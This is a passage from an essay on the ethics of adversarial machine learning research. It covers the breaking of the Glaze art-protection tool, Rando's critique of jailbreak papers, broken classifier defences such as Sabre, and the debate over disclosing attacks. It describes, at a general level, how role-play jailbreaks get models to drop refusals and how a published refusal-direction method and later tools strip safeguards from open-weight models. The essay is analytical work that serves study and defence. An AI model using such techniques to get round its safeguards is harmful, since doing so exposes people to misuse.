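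So the dispute depends partly on how many artists are like Mara, and there is some evidence that many are. Shawn Shan, who wrote Glaze's algorithm, said in the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* that most of the artists the lab talked to had already started to take their art down or upload only low-resolution copies to protect it from AI models. Some artists may have gone back to posting good copies because they trusted Glaze.

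Shan argued that these precautions hurt artists' careers, because artists get jobs by posting their work. That suggests many artists are in Jo's position too. An illustrator who can't get hired without showing their work may have no better option than Glaze, however weak it is.

It is also unclear how well artists understand the risks. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* reports that 59 percent of the artists surveyed had never heard of robots.txt, a file with which a website can ask automated programs not to copy it. This is a reason to doubt that most artists follow technical research on Glaze. But once those artists learned what the file was for, 77 percent of them doubted that AI companies would respect it, which suggests that people can distrust the companies even if they know little about the technology.

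Artists kept downloading the tools after the attack of June 2024. A year later, the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* put total downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million. The total in March 2025 was a little over seven million, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Even if they are, they could support either side, because the new users may have heard about the attack and thought Glaze worth having anyway, as Zhao's lab would expect, or nobody may have told them about it.

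To tell these explanations apart, researchers could take several hundred Glaze users, show a random half how often the attacks succeed, and record what everyone posts over the next few months. If the informed artists took pictures down or posted smaller ones, a false sense of security had been affecting their decisions. If they carried on as before, the Glaze team would be right that artists already allow for the risk. Comparing an art website's records from before and after June 2024 would be cheaper but less informative, because much else was changing for artists at the time.

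No experiment can settle who should decide for artists whether an attack is published when the information itself can do harm. Publishing helps Mara, who can now take her pictures down. It may hurt Jo, who was going to post anyway and now faces a few more mimics who know how to get around Glaze. Neither of them gets to choose whether the paper comes out. Zhao's lab has worked closely with artists since 2022 and can claim to know what they want, but its own reputation is tied to Glaze. Hönig and colleagues had no stake in the tool but much less contact with its users.

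The case for telling artists seems stronger the less mimics need the paper. Hönig and colleagues used low-effort techniques that were already available, so they probably taught artists more than they taught mimics. The balance would be different for an attack that took ingenuity to find. The LightShed team seems to have had a similar balance in mind. Foerster said in a statement from the University of Cambridge that "we must let creatives know that they are still at risk", and the team gives its code only to people who ask by email. In UTSA's *Researchers show AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk* (2025), the team presents its work as a call for better tools, not as an attack on the existing ones.

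A conference paper is also a poor way to warn illustrators. Hönig and colleagues sent a draft to Zhao's lab, which could change the program, but the artists had to decide whether to leave their pictures up.

### Whose power an attack serves

Some researchers think the worth of an attack depends on whom it helps and whom it weakens. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that the usual vocabulary of attackers and defenders hides this. Governments, employers and landlords often use machine learning on people who never agreed to it and can't opt out. When those people resist, security researchers call them attackers. A defence that stops a bank robber from evading face recognition with a mask also stops a protester from doing so.

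They give three examples of attacks that could do good. A photographer at a protest could alter her pictures before posting them, so that face recognition software can't identify the people in them. Someone who suspects that a company trained its model on his photograph could test whether it did, which might help him sue. And if a lender won't explain how its model makes decisions, people could attack the model to find out whether it uses race or gender. A company that secures its model against all three kinds of attack may see this as ordinary good engineering.

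Albert and colleagues also describe how an arms race could leave protesters worse off. In their scenario, protesters wear masks, and the government gets software that can recognize masked faces. They switch to clothing designed to confuse the cameras, and the government hardens its system with a publicly available toolkit. They try special glasses, and the government switches from faces to identifying people by their walk or irises. Each attack works for a while, but the surveillance ends up more invasive than at the start. Albert and colleagues therefore want companies to refuse to harden systems for governments that use them against protesters, though they admit that such voluntary rules have not worked well for spyware.

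In 2020 they conceded that the idea of protesters wearing special glasses might sound far-fetched. By August 2026, Caffier was covering anti-AI clothing as a fashion trend in *Trend Alert*, while Americans were angry about some 130,000 automated licence plate readers.

Few researchers develop attacks to protect people from a system, and Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) looked into why in *Adversarial for Good?*. NeurIPS had begun to require a broader impact statement with every paper, so the team examined the conference's 91 papers from 2020 on attacks against models or defences against those attacks, and read their statements. Three papers had none. Of the other 88, 62 treated making a model robust as good regardless of what the model was for, and only 11 clearly did not. Five discussed the ethics of doing the research. The military had helped to fund 32 of the 91 papers.

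The team also concluded that most of these researchers regard attackers as bad and defenders as good. The evidence for this is weaker than for the finding about robustness, where the margin is very large. The assumption appeared in 38 statements, fewer than half, while eight rejected it and 42 gave no indication either way. The four people who classified the statements had also chosen the themes, after reading most of the papers that the conference had singled out for distinction. Statements that a conference requires also may not reveal much about what their authors value.

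*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) proposes turning the idea into a field of research. It covers attacks motivated by legitimate human rights or humanitarian aims, provided they introduce no new kind of harm to society.

The attack on Glaze is a good example of this concern. Independent artists use Glaze to resist companies that trained models on their work without asking. Breaking it helps those companies, and Carlini was working at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells image generators. This helps explain why Zhao might see the study as an attack on people, and why he would not be reassured to hear that Carlini enjoys puzzles. Carlini's employer is no reason to doubt the results, which other teams have since confirmed.

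But it can be hard to tell whom a tool serves. A shirt that hides a protester from cameras can also hide a burglar. Entertainment companies that want to protect their intellectual property have also approached Zhao's lab, according to Chicago magazine. If a film studio used Glaze to stop hobbyists from imitating its cartoons, it would be serving the stronger party.

Someone who cares about the weaker party also has reason to test its tools. Imagine a protester who lives under a government that arrests people it identifies at demonstrations. She buys a shirt meant to defeat face recognition and goes to a march she would otherwise have avoided. If the shirt doesn't work, she may go to prison. Somebody who wanted to help her would have tried hard to break the shirt first and made sure she heard the result. If she had known that the shirt failed, she could have stayed at home, whereas an artist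 who learns that Glaze has failed can't recall pictures that people have already copied.

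## The case that attack research should make models safer

Javier Rando of ETH Zurich was one of the researchers who broke Glaze. Ten months later, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), he asked his colleagues to stop writing most papers about jailbreaks and complained that the subject had become "a new sort of ImageNet competition". ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and research teams spent years competing to classify them slightly more accurately than one another.

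Rando's advice is about how researchers should spend their time, and he accuses nobody of wrongdoing. It still matters ethically, because publishing an attack usually carries some risk, and under the Menlo Report, risk is acceptable only if the research will probably benefit society. If another jailbreak paper helps only its authors, even a small chance of misuse is hard to justify.

### The argument against another jailbreak paper

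Rando's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to make language models reliably behave as we want, and the researchers who could work on this have limited time.
2. Jailbreaks are useful because they test safeguards, and can expose weaknesses that nobody knew about.
3. Everybody already knows that role-play can get a model to drop its refusals. A new fictional scenario that works slightly more often exposes nothing new.
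4. Most jailbreak papers now offer small improvements of this kind.
5. So researchers should not work on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

A good reason for an attack might be that it reveals a new kind of weakness or breaks a defence whose makers claim it is strong. Rando also wants people to study new kinds of system, such as agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The attack on Glaze had a good reason, since artists had been told that the tool protected them. Slightly changing an old jailbreak to get it past a patch does not qualify, because it is already well known that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

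Rando compares jailbreaks with buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside memory for and may take control of it. After a famous article explained the technique, the papers that mattered presented fundamentally new ways to exploit the weakness or ways to protect against it. Security researchers did not write hundreds of papers on slightly different overflows. Rando also points out that people who test models still use one well-known automated attack from 2023 and ignore its marginally better successors. This suggests that the successors taught us little.

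Rando does not count the papers, so the fourth premise rests mostly on his reading of the field. A survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gives it some support. They sorted published jailbreaks into seven types by how they work, and most of those since 2023 belonged to three types. Attacks of the same type can still differ in ways that matter, so this doesn't show that most of the papers were redundant. They also found that studies of defences were far fewer and less varied than studies of attacks, which suggests that some of the effort could usefully move from attacks to defences.

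### Three objections that Rando records

Rando added his colleagues' objections to the post, along with his replies. One objection was that researchers tend to overrate the importance of their own work. Rando agrees, and suggests asking outsiders while the project is still an idea. But outsiders make mistakes too, and one asked in 2017 might well have agreed with Carlini that backdoors would be uninteresting.

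Others said that small papers bring new people into the field, and that the knowledge these people build up may one day lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but would rather newcomers learned on more promising problems. That seems right for someone with an experienced supervisor, but a student working alone might learn more from a modest attack that works than from six months of failing to break a strong defence. The student can still learn from the work without publishing it at a main conference.

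The third objection was that systems were already getting harder to attack. Rando agreed, but thought most of the improvement came from companies surrounding their models with other components that outsiders couldn't inspect. This protected users from current risks, but it made it harder to tell whether anyone understood the underlying problem better, and attackers had still found some way to break every system.

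### Why progress on language models is hard to measure

Two months before the post, Carlini and three co-authors gave a more pessimistic account of the field in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers.

An attacker making an ordinary adversarial example might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and most people couldn't say whether a chatbot's bomb instructions would work. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. Someone who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence will get one, but will learn nothing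 about the model.

Image attacks are also easier to search for than text attacks. An attacker with access to a classifier can use its gradient to find which way to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, and then make many small changes in that direction. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so this method works much less well on text, and people still find better jailbreaks than programs do. Developers who can't search for the worst possible attack can only train a model against attacks that somebody has already found.

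Researchers usually score the results by having another language model judge whether each answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. In the extreme case, a developer could get a perfect safety score by building the same judge into the product as a filter, since the filter would block every answer the judge would mark as harmful. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's experiment.

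Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of this work may produce no meaningful progress. Their warning supports Rando's complaint about small improvements, because a gain of five percentage points means little if nobody knows what the points measure. But it also makes it harder to demand that attack research make models safer, because if researchers can't reliably tell whether a model has become safer, they can't tell which papers met the demand.

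### The older complaint about unrealistic attacks

Before language models, critics mostly complained that the attacks were unrealistic. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined papers that claimed to improve security by defending classifiers against tiny changes to an image. In the standard setup, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. The researchers looked for a real attacker who would face these limits and didn't find one.

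The most common example in these papers was the altered stop sign. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This needs no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs. A carmaker that worked only on making its classifier resistant to tiny changes would not address the more likely danger of a covered or missing sign.

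Gilmer and colleagues then tested the best defence at the time for a classifier of handwritten digits, which resisted small changes well. When they altered only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, the classifier got every image wrong. Many defences also made classifiers less accurate on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake. The researchers advised others in the field either to start from what real attackers do or to present the work as a contribution to machine learning, without claiming that it improved security.

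Four years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, made a similar complaint about the whole field. They reported that actual attackers used simple tactics, and that people who run machine learning systems had therefore given low priority to defences against the academic attacks. The complaint survives in some areas. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns software that watches a network for intruders. An intruder can't see the software's gradients and usually can't query it, so the paper considers most defences against gradient attacks a poor use of money. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests a possible reply, that an attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep the ones that help, but it assumes that attackers would do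 this and gives no example of one who did.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because anyone who can type can try one on a product that millions of people use. But users can type anything, which is part of why jailbreaks are so hard to define and measure. By contrast, researchers could precisely measure tiny changes to images, but Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues had introduced these as a toy problem. They hoped the solutions would carry over to other problems, which so far has mostly not happened.

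Rando and colleagues respond by asking researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real security problem or trying to advance scientific understanding. A security paper can be vague about what counts as harm if the danger is clear and immediate. A scientific paper should choose a narrow problem that allows exact measurement, even if no real attacker would ever face it. This division seems sensible, and it would have prevented much of what Gilmer and colleagues objected to.

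### Thirteen broken defences

One kind of attack that Rando recommends is breaking supposedly strong defences, which researchers have done for years. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that the machine learning conference ICLR had accepted that year, and got round seven. They found that some defences shared the flaw of hiding the gradient, which made the usual attacks fail, although other methods could still find adversarial examples.

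Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose defences that were built on different ideas and had appeared at leading machine learning conferences. They reported every defence they had initially selected, not only those that failed. All thirteen were much weaker than claimed, and most gave no extra protection.

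Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. Most designers had tested their defence with an attack made for an earlier one, and hadn't adapted the attack properly. The team described each of its attempts from the first reading onwards, including its initial guesses, so that others could learn to do the same. It also contacted the designers before submitting the paper. All but one group replied, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

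This work changed how researchers tested defences. In 2017 almost no defence paper included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet the thirteen failures came from this later period, so researchers were running adaptive attacks but had not yet learned to run them well.

Rigorous testing did not carry over well to language models either. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that twelve recent defences for language models failed under stronger testing, although most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. They considered such defences to be worse tested than image defences had been a decade earlier.

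### The Sabre case

In 2024 IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence for classifiers. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, claimed it was about three times as robust as the best existing defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that some of the results were mathematically impossible.

Suppose each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and an attacker may change it by up to 0.5. The attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can't tell the ten digits apart when their images are identical, so it can be right at most 10 percent of the time. The Sabre paper reported accuracy above 60 percent. It also reported that on one task the classifier was more accurate under attack than without an attack. Carlini thought these mistakes were so well understood that he had GPT-4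 point them out.

The cause was a line in the code for testing Sabre. It replaced part of the gradient with a rough estimate, although the true gradient was available, so the attack searched in the wrong direction. When Carlini corrected the line, accuracy under attack fell to 0 percent, though on handwritten digits he also had to run the attack for longer. The designers then released changed versions of the code, and Carlini broke three of these as well, each time by changing one line, in the last case by adding a minus sign.

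In their reply, which Carlini printed in full, the designers explained that Sabre removes noise and filters more strongly when an image contains more of it, which could make attacked images easier to classify. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the images unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones the designers had used. The designers had also taken "adaptive attack" to mean the best of a set of existing attacks, and considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the scope of their paper. This may have been an honest misunderstanding, but a published defence is of little use if it works only against attackers who haven't read about it.

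In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) called his attack "entirely uninteresting" and said there was nothing new to learn from the third break, so curiosity doesn't explain why he persisted. He had emailed the designers six times in six weeks and asked the conference organisers for help. By then he had broken more than 30 published defences. He thought hundreds of other people could do this work, and offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defence before he did.

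Breaking Sabre made no model safer. The main benefit was to give engineers looking for a defence a reason not to use it, at a time when companies were beginning to depend on such research. Carlini also hoped that reviewers would learn to spot impossible claims, since the same conference had accepted a defence with similar errors the year before. But people who read about a published attack may not act on it. Sabre's designers knew that ME-Net, a related defence, was among the thirteen broken in 2020, yet they compared their results with it and didn't mention that it was broken.

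### Have published attacks led to stronger models?

Some recent models are much harder to jailbreak than their predecessors. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two models released six months apart. Experts found a general way round both models' safeguards against biological misuse, but the newer model took them about 40 times as long. Davies, a member of the institute, gave the times as ten minutes and seven hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

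Davies credits companies that invested in protecting their models against particular kinds of misuse. Experts needed about five hours to get round safeguards against biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were not much more resistant, as capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. This is good evidence that work on safeguards makes models harder to misuse. It is weaker evidence for publishing attacks, because the institute also works directly with developers on fixes, and a company could strengthen its model without anyone else reading how the attack worked.

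Xu and colleagues ran 13 published attacks on ten language models. On average, the attacks succeeded 59 percent of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared with 17 percent against OpenAI's later o1-mini and 23 percent against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They suggest that testing by outsiders contributed to the improvement, along with training models to reason about safety before they answer. They also checked whether the newer models had merely seen the test questions during training, and concluded that this couldn't explain the whole improvement.

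Two models in their figures don't fit this account. Attacks on DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, both more recent than GPT-3.5-Turbo, succeeded 62 percent of the time. One published attack almost never worked on several other newer models but succeeded at least 95 percent of the time on these two. Every company could read the same papers, so publication alone can't explain why some models improved. It may have helped the companies that were willing to spend money on the problem, while giving attackers methods to try on everyone else's models.

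*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it reports how a new attack performed on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the attack was disclosed. The attack was much less effective than before, and four older published attacks failed completely on one set of requests. OpenAI may have used the disclosure, but it had also updated the model in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the disclosure.

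Resistance to old attacks may also be weak evidence of resistance to new ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models and found that fixed, familiar attacks hardly worked any more, while attacks that adapted to the model's answers sometimes did. The newest model was the least robust to the attacks that all three faced. Rando would expect roughly this result if companies had patched the known attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

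None of these studies shows what would have happened if the attacks had stayed private. To find out, researchers could take pairs of equally effective attacks, publish one of each pair at random, and see whether later models resisted the published ones better. The experiment would need care, since the researchers would have to keep some working attacks from the companies for a while. Researchers could also compare companies that publicly fund safety work with companies that don't.

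### Four things that "safer" can mean

People who say that attack research should make models safer may want different things. If they want a model to make fewer dangerous mistakes after retraining, then an attack is worthwhile only if developers can use it to improve the model. This would rule out breaking Sabre and the thirteen defences, since those attacks usually showed that a defence was useless and the classifier was as weak as before. It would also rule out breaking Glaze, which isn't a model.

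Making a product safer is easier than making the model itself safer, because a company can filter requests, ban users or require a human check without changing the model. Requiring attack research to make products safer would exclude most attacks on digit classifiers that nobody uses, as well as any attack on a real product if the company already knows about the attack and can't stop it. But it would allow a lot of work that Rando finds dull. If a small variation on an old jailbreak works on a chatbot that millions of people use, the company ought to hear about it, even if no conference should accept a paper on it.

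Routine testing also serves this aim. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared small models trained separately on the same kinds of data and found that a jailbreak that worked on one might not work on another. Each new model may therefore need its own tests, even for familiar attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) turns published attacks into a standard test that companies can use when deciding whether to release a model. It selects attacks by how they work, so an attack with a new mechanism would probably improve it more than a variation on an old one.

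Researchers can also use attacks to protect people by showing them what not to rely on. By this reasoning, the studies of Glaze and Sabre were worth doing even if nobody could repair either. Another role-play jailbreak usually wouldn't protect people in this way, because those who follow the subject already know that chatbots can be jailbroken and the others won't read the paper. An attack also wouldn't protect people in this way if the warning never reached those who need it.

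Finally, an attack might show that a whole kind of defence cannot work, so that nobody wastes more time on it. *Obfuscated Gradients* came close to this by identifying a flaw that several defences shared. Sabre's failure is much less informative, because a bug in one team's test is weak evidence about other ways of cleaning up images. Accepting only this aim would rule out nearly all attacks on individual products, including those that led companies to fix something.

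Breaking many defences doesn't prove that others will fail. Tramèr and colleagues noted that some of the thirteen techniques might still help if used differently. The argument about grey images is a proof, because no future classifier can recognise digits that the attacker has erased. Most attack research can show only that a defence has failed and that similar ones deserve suspicion.

Rando's advice combines several of these aims. Breaking a defence presented as strong mainly informs people, while studying agents may lead to safer products. The advice is more reasonable than a rule that every attack must produce a better model, but it is also harder to apply, because a reviewer who cares about products and one who cares about understanding could both follow it and disagree about the same paper.

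### Attacks as science, and critics who don't want to help

A strict requirement that attack research make models safer would have ruled out some of the work that started the field. Gilmer and colleagues point out that much of the research on small changes to images began without any security motivation. Researchers wanted to know why these changes fooled neural networks, and the answer could help explain how the networks work even if no attacker ever used the technique.

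Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, added a note defending this kind of basic research because he thought that studying small changes could reveal how deep networks work and might help security later. Rando and colleagues also accept scientific understanding as a reason for attacking models, if the problem is defined precisely enough for others to build on the result. Rando's position is therefore less narrow than the title of his post. A jailbreak paper could be worth writing if it explains why models fail, even if no company can fix the failure.

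Others object because they don't want to work for the companies. Shoemaker (2025), a literary scholar at Texas A&M University, complains in the position paper *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* that computer scientists treat interpretation as a way to repair models that have gone wrong. Shoemaker wants literary scholars to join the work because language is their subject and because interpreting a text can have purposes other than improving a product.

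The main example is the discovery of "glitch tokens". A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and in early 2023 two researchers, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, found some that made OpenAI's models behave strangely. When one user asked a model to repeat such a token, it answered with an insult. Some of the tokens were usernames, and others came from computer code or a Japanese mobile game. The leading explanation was that the tokens were in the model's vocabulary but not in its training text, so the model had never learned what to do with them.

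This discovery could help a developer clean up a vocabulary, but Shoemaker is more interested in the debate that followed. People began to question the common view that models represent words with similar meanings close together in a space with many dimensions. Some commenters suspected that distance in this space might not correspond to similarity as researchers had assumed. Someone who cares about language could find that worth knowing even if the model never improves.

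Shoemaker doesn't think literary scholars can do this work without being complicit. Many people who study these failures share goals that Shoemaker rejects, and companies can use whatever a critic publishes about a model's odd behaviour to train the next one. Shoemaker calls this "critique on the payroll", and adds that the critic may not even get paid. Shoemaker still recommends taking part, because otherwise computer scientists and private companies will decide alone what it means to interpret a model.

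A critic who attacks a model without trying to make it safer doesn't seem to breach any duty. A theatre critic doesn't have to help the producer sell tickets, and a scholar who shows that a chatbot misunderstands poetry has put nobody in danger. But if the scholar also shows readers how to extract private letters from the chatbot, he or she owes something to the people who wrote them, as any other researcher would, and disliking the company is no excuse for exposing those people.

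## The case for open publication and the case for withholding

Suppose a researcher has worked out how to extract private letters from a chatbot. She could publish the exact inputs that worked, describe the weakness in general terms, or tell only the company. People who favour publishing everything mostly consider how other researchers, users and developers could use the information, while those who would hold some of it back worry mostly about attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves.

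### Open by default

Carlini left Google DeepMind in March 2025, mainly because of a disagreement about publication. He believes the science of flaws in machine learning should be "open by default". He wrote that getting papers approved had become so difficult that he managed it only by being willing to "just force my way through". He chose not to describe his specific complaints, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind's leaders were worried about attackers or about the company's image.

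He argues that researchers need to learn from each other because they still have a lot to learn about security, they don't have much time, and no single company will work everything out. He doesn't expect companies to publish how they train their best models, but he thinks safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". If one company discovers how to stop chatbots from leaking letters and keeps the method to itself, people whose letters are in other companies' models are no safer.

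Publishing by default allows exceptions, and Carlini himself has reported some flaws privately. Under this default, anyone who wants to withhold a result has to give a reason.

Another common argument for publication is that a flaw exists whether or not anybody writes about it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used adversarial examples to make chatbots misread pictures. One small alteration led ChatGPT to recommend a $50 watch over a $440 one. The team notified xAI, whose chatbot answers questions publicly on the social network X, but got no reply. It then published, reasoning that the flaws probably existed regardless of its work and that defensive research needs openness. As with the attack on Glaze, the argument is convincing because the techniques were already public, here for over a decade.

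For a new technique, the argument depends on how likely other people are to discover it. The best evidence comes from ordinary software. In the same discussion as Stanley, Clemens Lang of Red Hat reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws while the flaws were still under embargo. Douglas Bagnall added that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing program Samba were reported more than once. Duplicate reports show that several people can find the same bug, but these all came from people who wanted it fixed. Criminals don't report bugs, so nobody knows how many of these they had also found.

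Publication can also help users choose between products. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, considers whether public knowledge of a flaw in a model's behaviour would help consumers pick safer products, according to its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would want to know if one encourages delusions, but wouldn't need the exact prompts that showed it. Putting pressure on a developer may take more detail, because a company can more easily dismiss a flaw that nobody else can reproduce.

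Some researchers release whole attack tools. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) came with software that uses a group of AI agents to attack other AI systems. In the ethics statement, the researchers explain that security teams and buyers of AI systems had no independent way to test them. They considered vetting everyone who asked for the software but decided against it, partly because the delay would slow defenders too. They also thought that the typical attacker would lack the expertise to use it and that well-funded attackers could build something similar themselves. These two points don't address attackers who have the expertise to use the software but not the funding to build their own.

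### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

The attackers in between are central to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examines when publishing research reduces misuse. The paper followed OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early text generator. Critics objected with arguments from computer security, and two master's students built and released their own copy to show that holding it back was futile.

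One of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples is a method, published in 2003, for making a building's master key from an ordinary tenant's key. Under their framework, publication gives burglars little if most of them already know the method or would soon learn it from one another. Otherwise, its value to them depends on whether they would read the article, understand it and have the tools. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the method but not to discover it. How much a researcher publishes affects who is in that zone, because a new idea mostly helps experts who had nearly thought of it, while finished code helps beginners.

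The building's owners probably didn't know about the trick, so publication would tell them something new. But knowing about a problem protects people only if somebody works on a solution, a good solution exists, and it reaches everyone who needs it. In this case, the researcher knew of no simple and complete remedy other than giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks building by building.

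A patch can usually fix a software bug completely, and many computers install patches automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosure often improves security under these conditions, but they warn AI researchers against assuming the same is true of AI without checking whether the conditions hold. In one case they cite, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

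In Elastic's *Why we release our security research* (2019), researchers at the security company Endgame defended their record of releasing attack tools. They had published a defence with each attack and looked for critics with no stake in the release. But they thought text generators were different, because these attack human perception and there would always be "unpatched" people who were new to the internet.

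The framework covers only security, so a paper that fails its test may still be worth publishing for its scientific value. Shevlane and Dafoe also focused mostly on people using AI to attack others, not on attacks on AI. Flaws in models are usually harder to fix than software bugs, but easier to fix than the locks.

Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots will stay vulnerable to altered pictures for the near future, which weakens the case for publishing. They reply that there are other ways to protect people, such as X limiting how widely its chatbot's answers spread and users being more sceptical. The first suggestion is useful to X, but the second is the kind of advice Shevlane and Dafoe worried about, because it leaves users with a problem that has no good solution.

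Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument, often made by researchers, that publishing a paper makes no difference because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If ten teams have each found the same attack and all reason this way, all ten publish, even if everyone would be safer had none of them done so. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They apply this even to work that is already public, which seems less reasonable, since withholding a paper does not protect anyone from attackers who can read the same method elsewhere.

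### What later work has added

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses part of the framework mathematically. The paper is about releasing whole models, but the arithmetic works just as well for publishing an attack. If a group without access would need 1/λ years on average to get the same capability another way, then on Commey's assumptions the chance that it still lacks the capability after t years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to the group, releasing it today raises the expected value of what the group has at year t by q × e^(−λt).

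Commey's assumed starting values give sophisticated attackers an average wait of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years. One year after release, it has added 39 percent of q for those attackers and 50 percent for defenders. Amateur attackers with no other source gain nearly all of q. Withholding therefore delays defenders more than it delays sophisticated attackers, but it delays amateurs most. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because misuse by amateurs and irreversible losses may outweigh the benefit to defenders.

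Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, question whether disclosure still works well even for ordinary software. They argue that it worked because attackers usually didn't know about the flaw, vendors could patch it before anyone else found it, and users had time to install the patch before attackers worked out what it fixed. AI is weakening all three conditions. In their mathematical model, giving both sides the same AI system at once does not help defenders, who have to write, test and distribute a patch, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. They favor giving defenders access first. The result depends partly on a panel of language models' estimates of AI capabilities, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

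Even information about defences can help attackers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested nine attacks on 181 models and found that a company can sometimes improve its security by hiding that it has a defence at all. The broader question of how to tilt the balance between attackers and defenders towards safety is still open, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

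### What happened after one attack became public

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published a way to remove the refusals from an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. People could already do this by retraining a model. The new method was simpler and cost less than $5 for a large model, but the researchers judged that it "does not substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing models openly. They also hoped that showing how fragile the safeguards were would inform policy.

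In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) counted models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. From January 2024 to October 2025, about 89 new ones appeared each month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Then a free tool made it possible to remove safeguards with a single command, and the monthly average rose to about 338 over the next four and a half months. Other users repackaged each model 2.4 times on average, so copies tend to survive when the original disappears.

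This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's point that tools help people who couldn't have used the idea without them. They also advise researchers to judge a paper by the methods it is likely to lead to, and by that standard Arditi and colleagues asked too narrow a question. Their answer may still have been right. The average of 89 covers months before and after their paper, so it can't show whether the paper changed anything.

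The counts are also a poor measure of harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, but the classification relied on a single language model, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The number of new applications had also begun to climb in mid-2025, before the tool existed, as the models became easier to install. Modified models do cause harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but this doesn't show how much harm any one paper added.

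### Publishing part of an attack

Researchers can publish everything, publish nothing, or do something in between, and they follow no common rule. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attack research, notes that some papers release code, some delay it, and some include a statement about disclosure.

Researchers can publish a finding without the method. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11 to about 19 percent across eight open-weight models. It identifies the broad kinds of jailbreak that worked best but leaves out the prompts, the code and the names of the particular attacks. Publishing these could have helped attackers, and it could have let developers train their models on the test and get better scores without making the models safer.

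The MLCommons team didn't publish how each model did on each kind of harm because it couldn't yet say how large the errors in those figures might be. A wrong figure about child exploitation could lead attackers to a weak model or unfairly damage the reputation of a strong one.

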